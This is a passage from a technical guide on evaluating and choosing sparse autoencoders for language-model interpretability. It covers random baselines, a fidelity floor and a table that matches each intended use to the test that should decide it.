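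3. Compute every score for partly random autoencoders too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this comparison and found small gaps. For probing, the baseline to use is the one with a frozen encoder. Ignoring any score on which the trained autoencoder doesn't beat its baseline by more than the spread between seeds is a judgement, but a cautious one.

4. Use fidelity as a floor. The researcher sets a minimum before looking at the candidates and then stops ranking by fidelity above it. The toy experiments support giving up the ranking, but no experiment shows where the floor should be. It should apply only at L0 values that survived the sweep, since at a lower L0 it could exclude a correct dictionary. A floor below the explained variance of the frozen-decoder baseline, 57% on Gemma 2 2B, would exclude very little.

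5. Decide by the intended use. The tests below are judgement, based on the failures found in toy data and language models.

| Intended use | Test that should decide |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a known concept | Recall on labelled examples, including specific cases that another latent might absorb, compared with a linear probe trained on the same labels |
| Steering or editing | Effect on new prompts, including effects on things that should stay the same |
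| Tracing how a model produces an output | Share of the output that comes from the reconstruction error |
| Looking for unknown concepts | Agreement between runs above the random level, and performance on combinations withheld from training |

A single autoencoder may not suit all of these uses. In *SAEBench*, editing scores were best at a higher L0 than interpretability scores, which a language model judge assigns. A team that needs both editing and interpretability may do better to train two autoencoders than to choose an intermediate L0.
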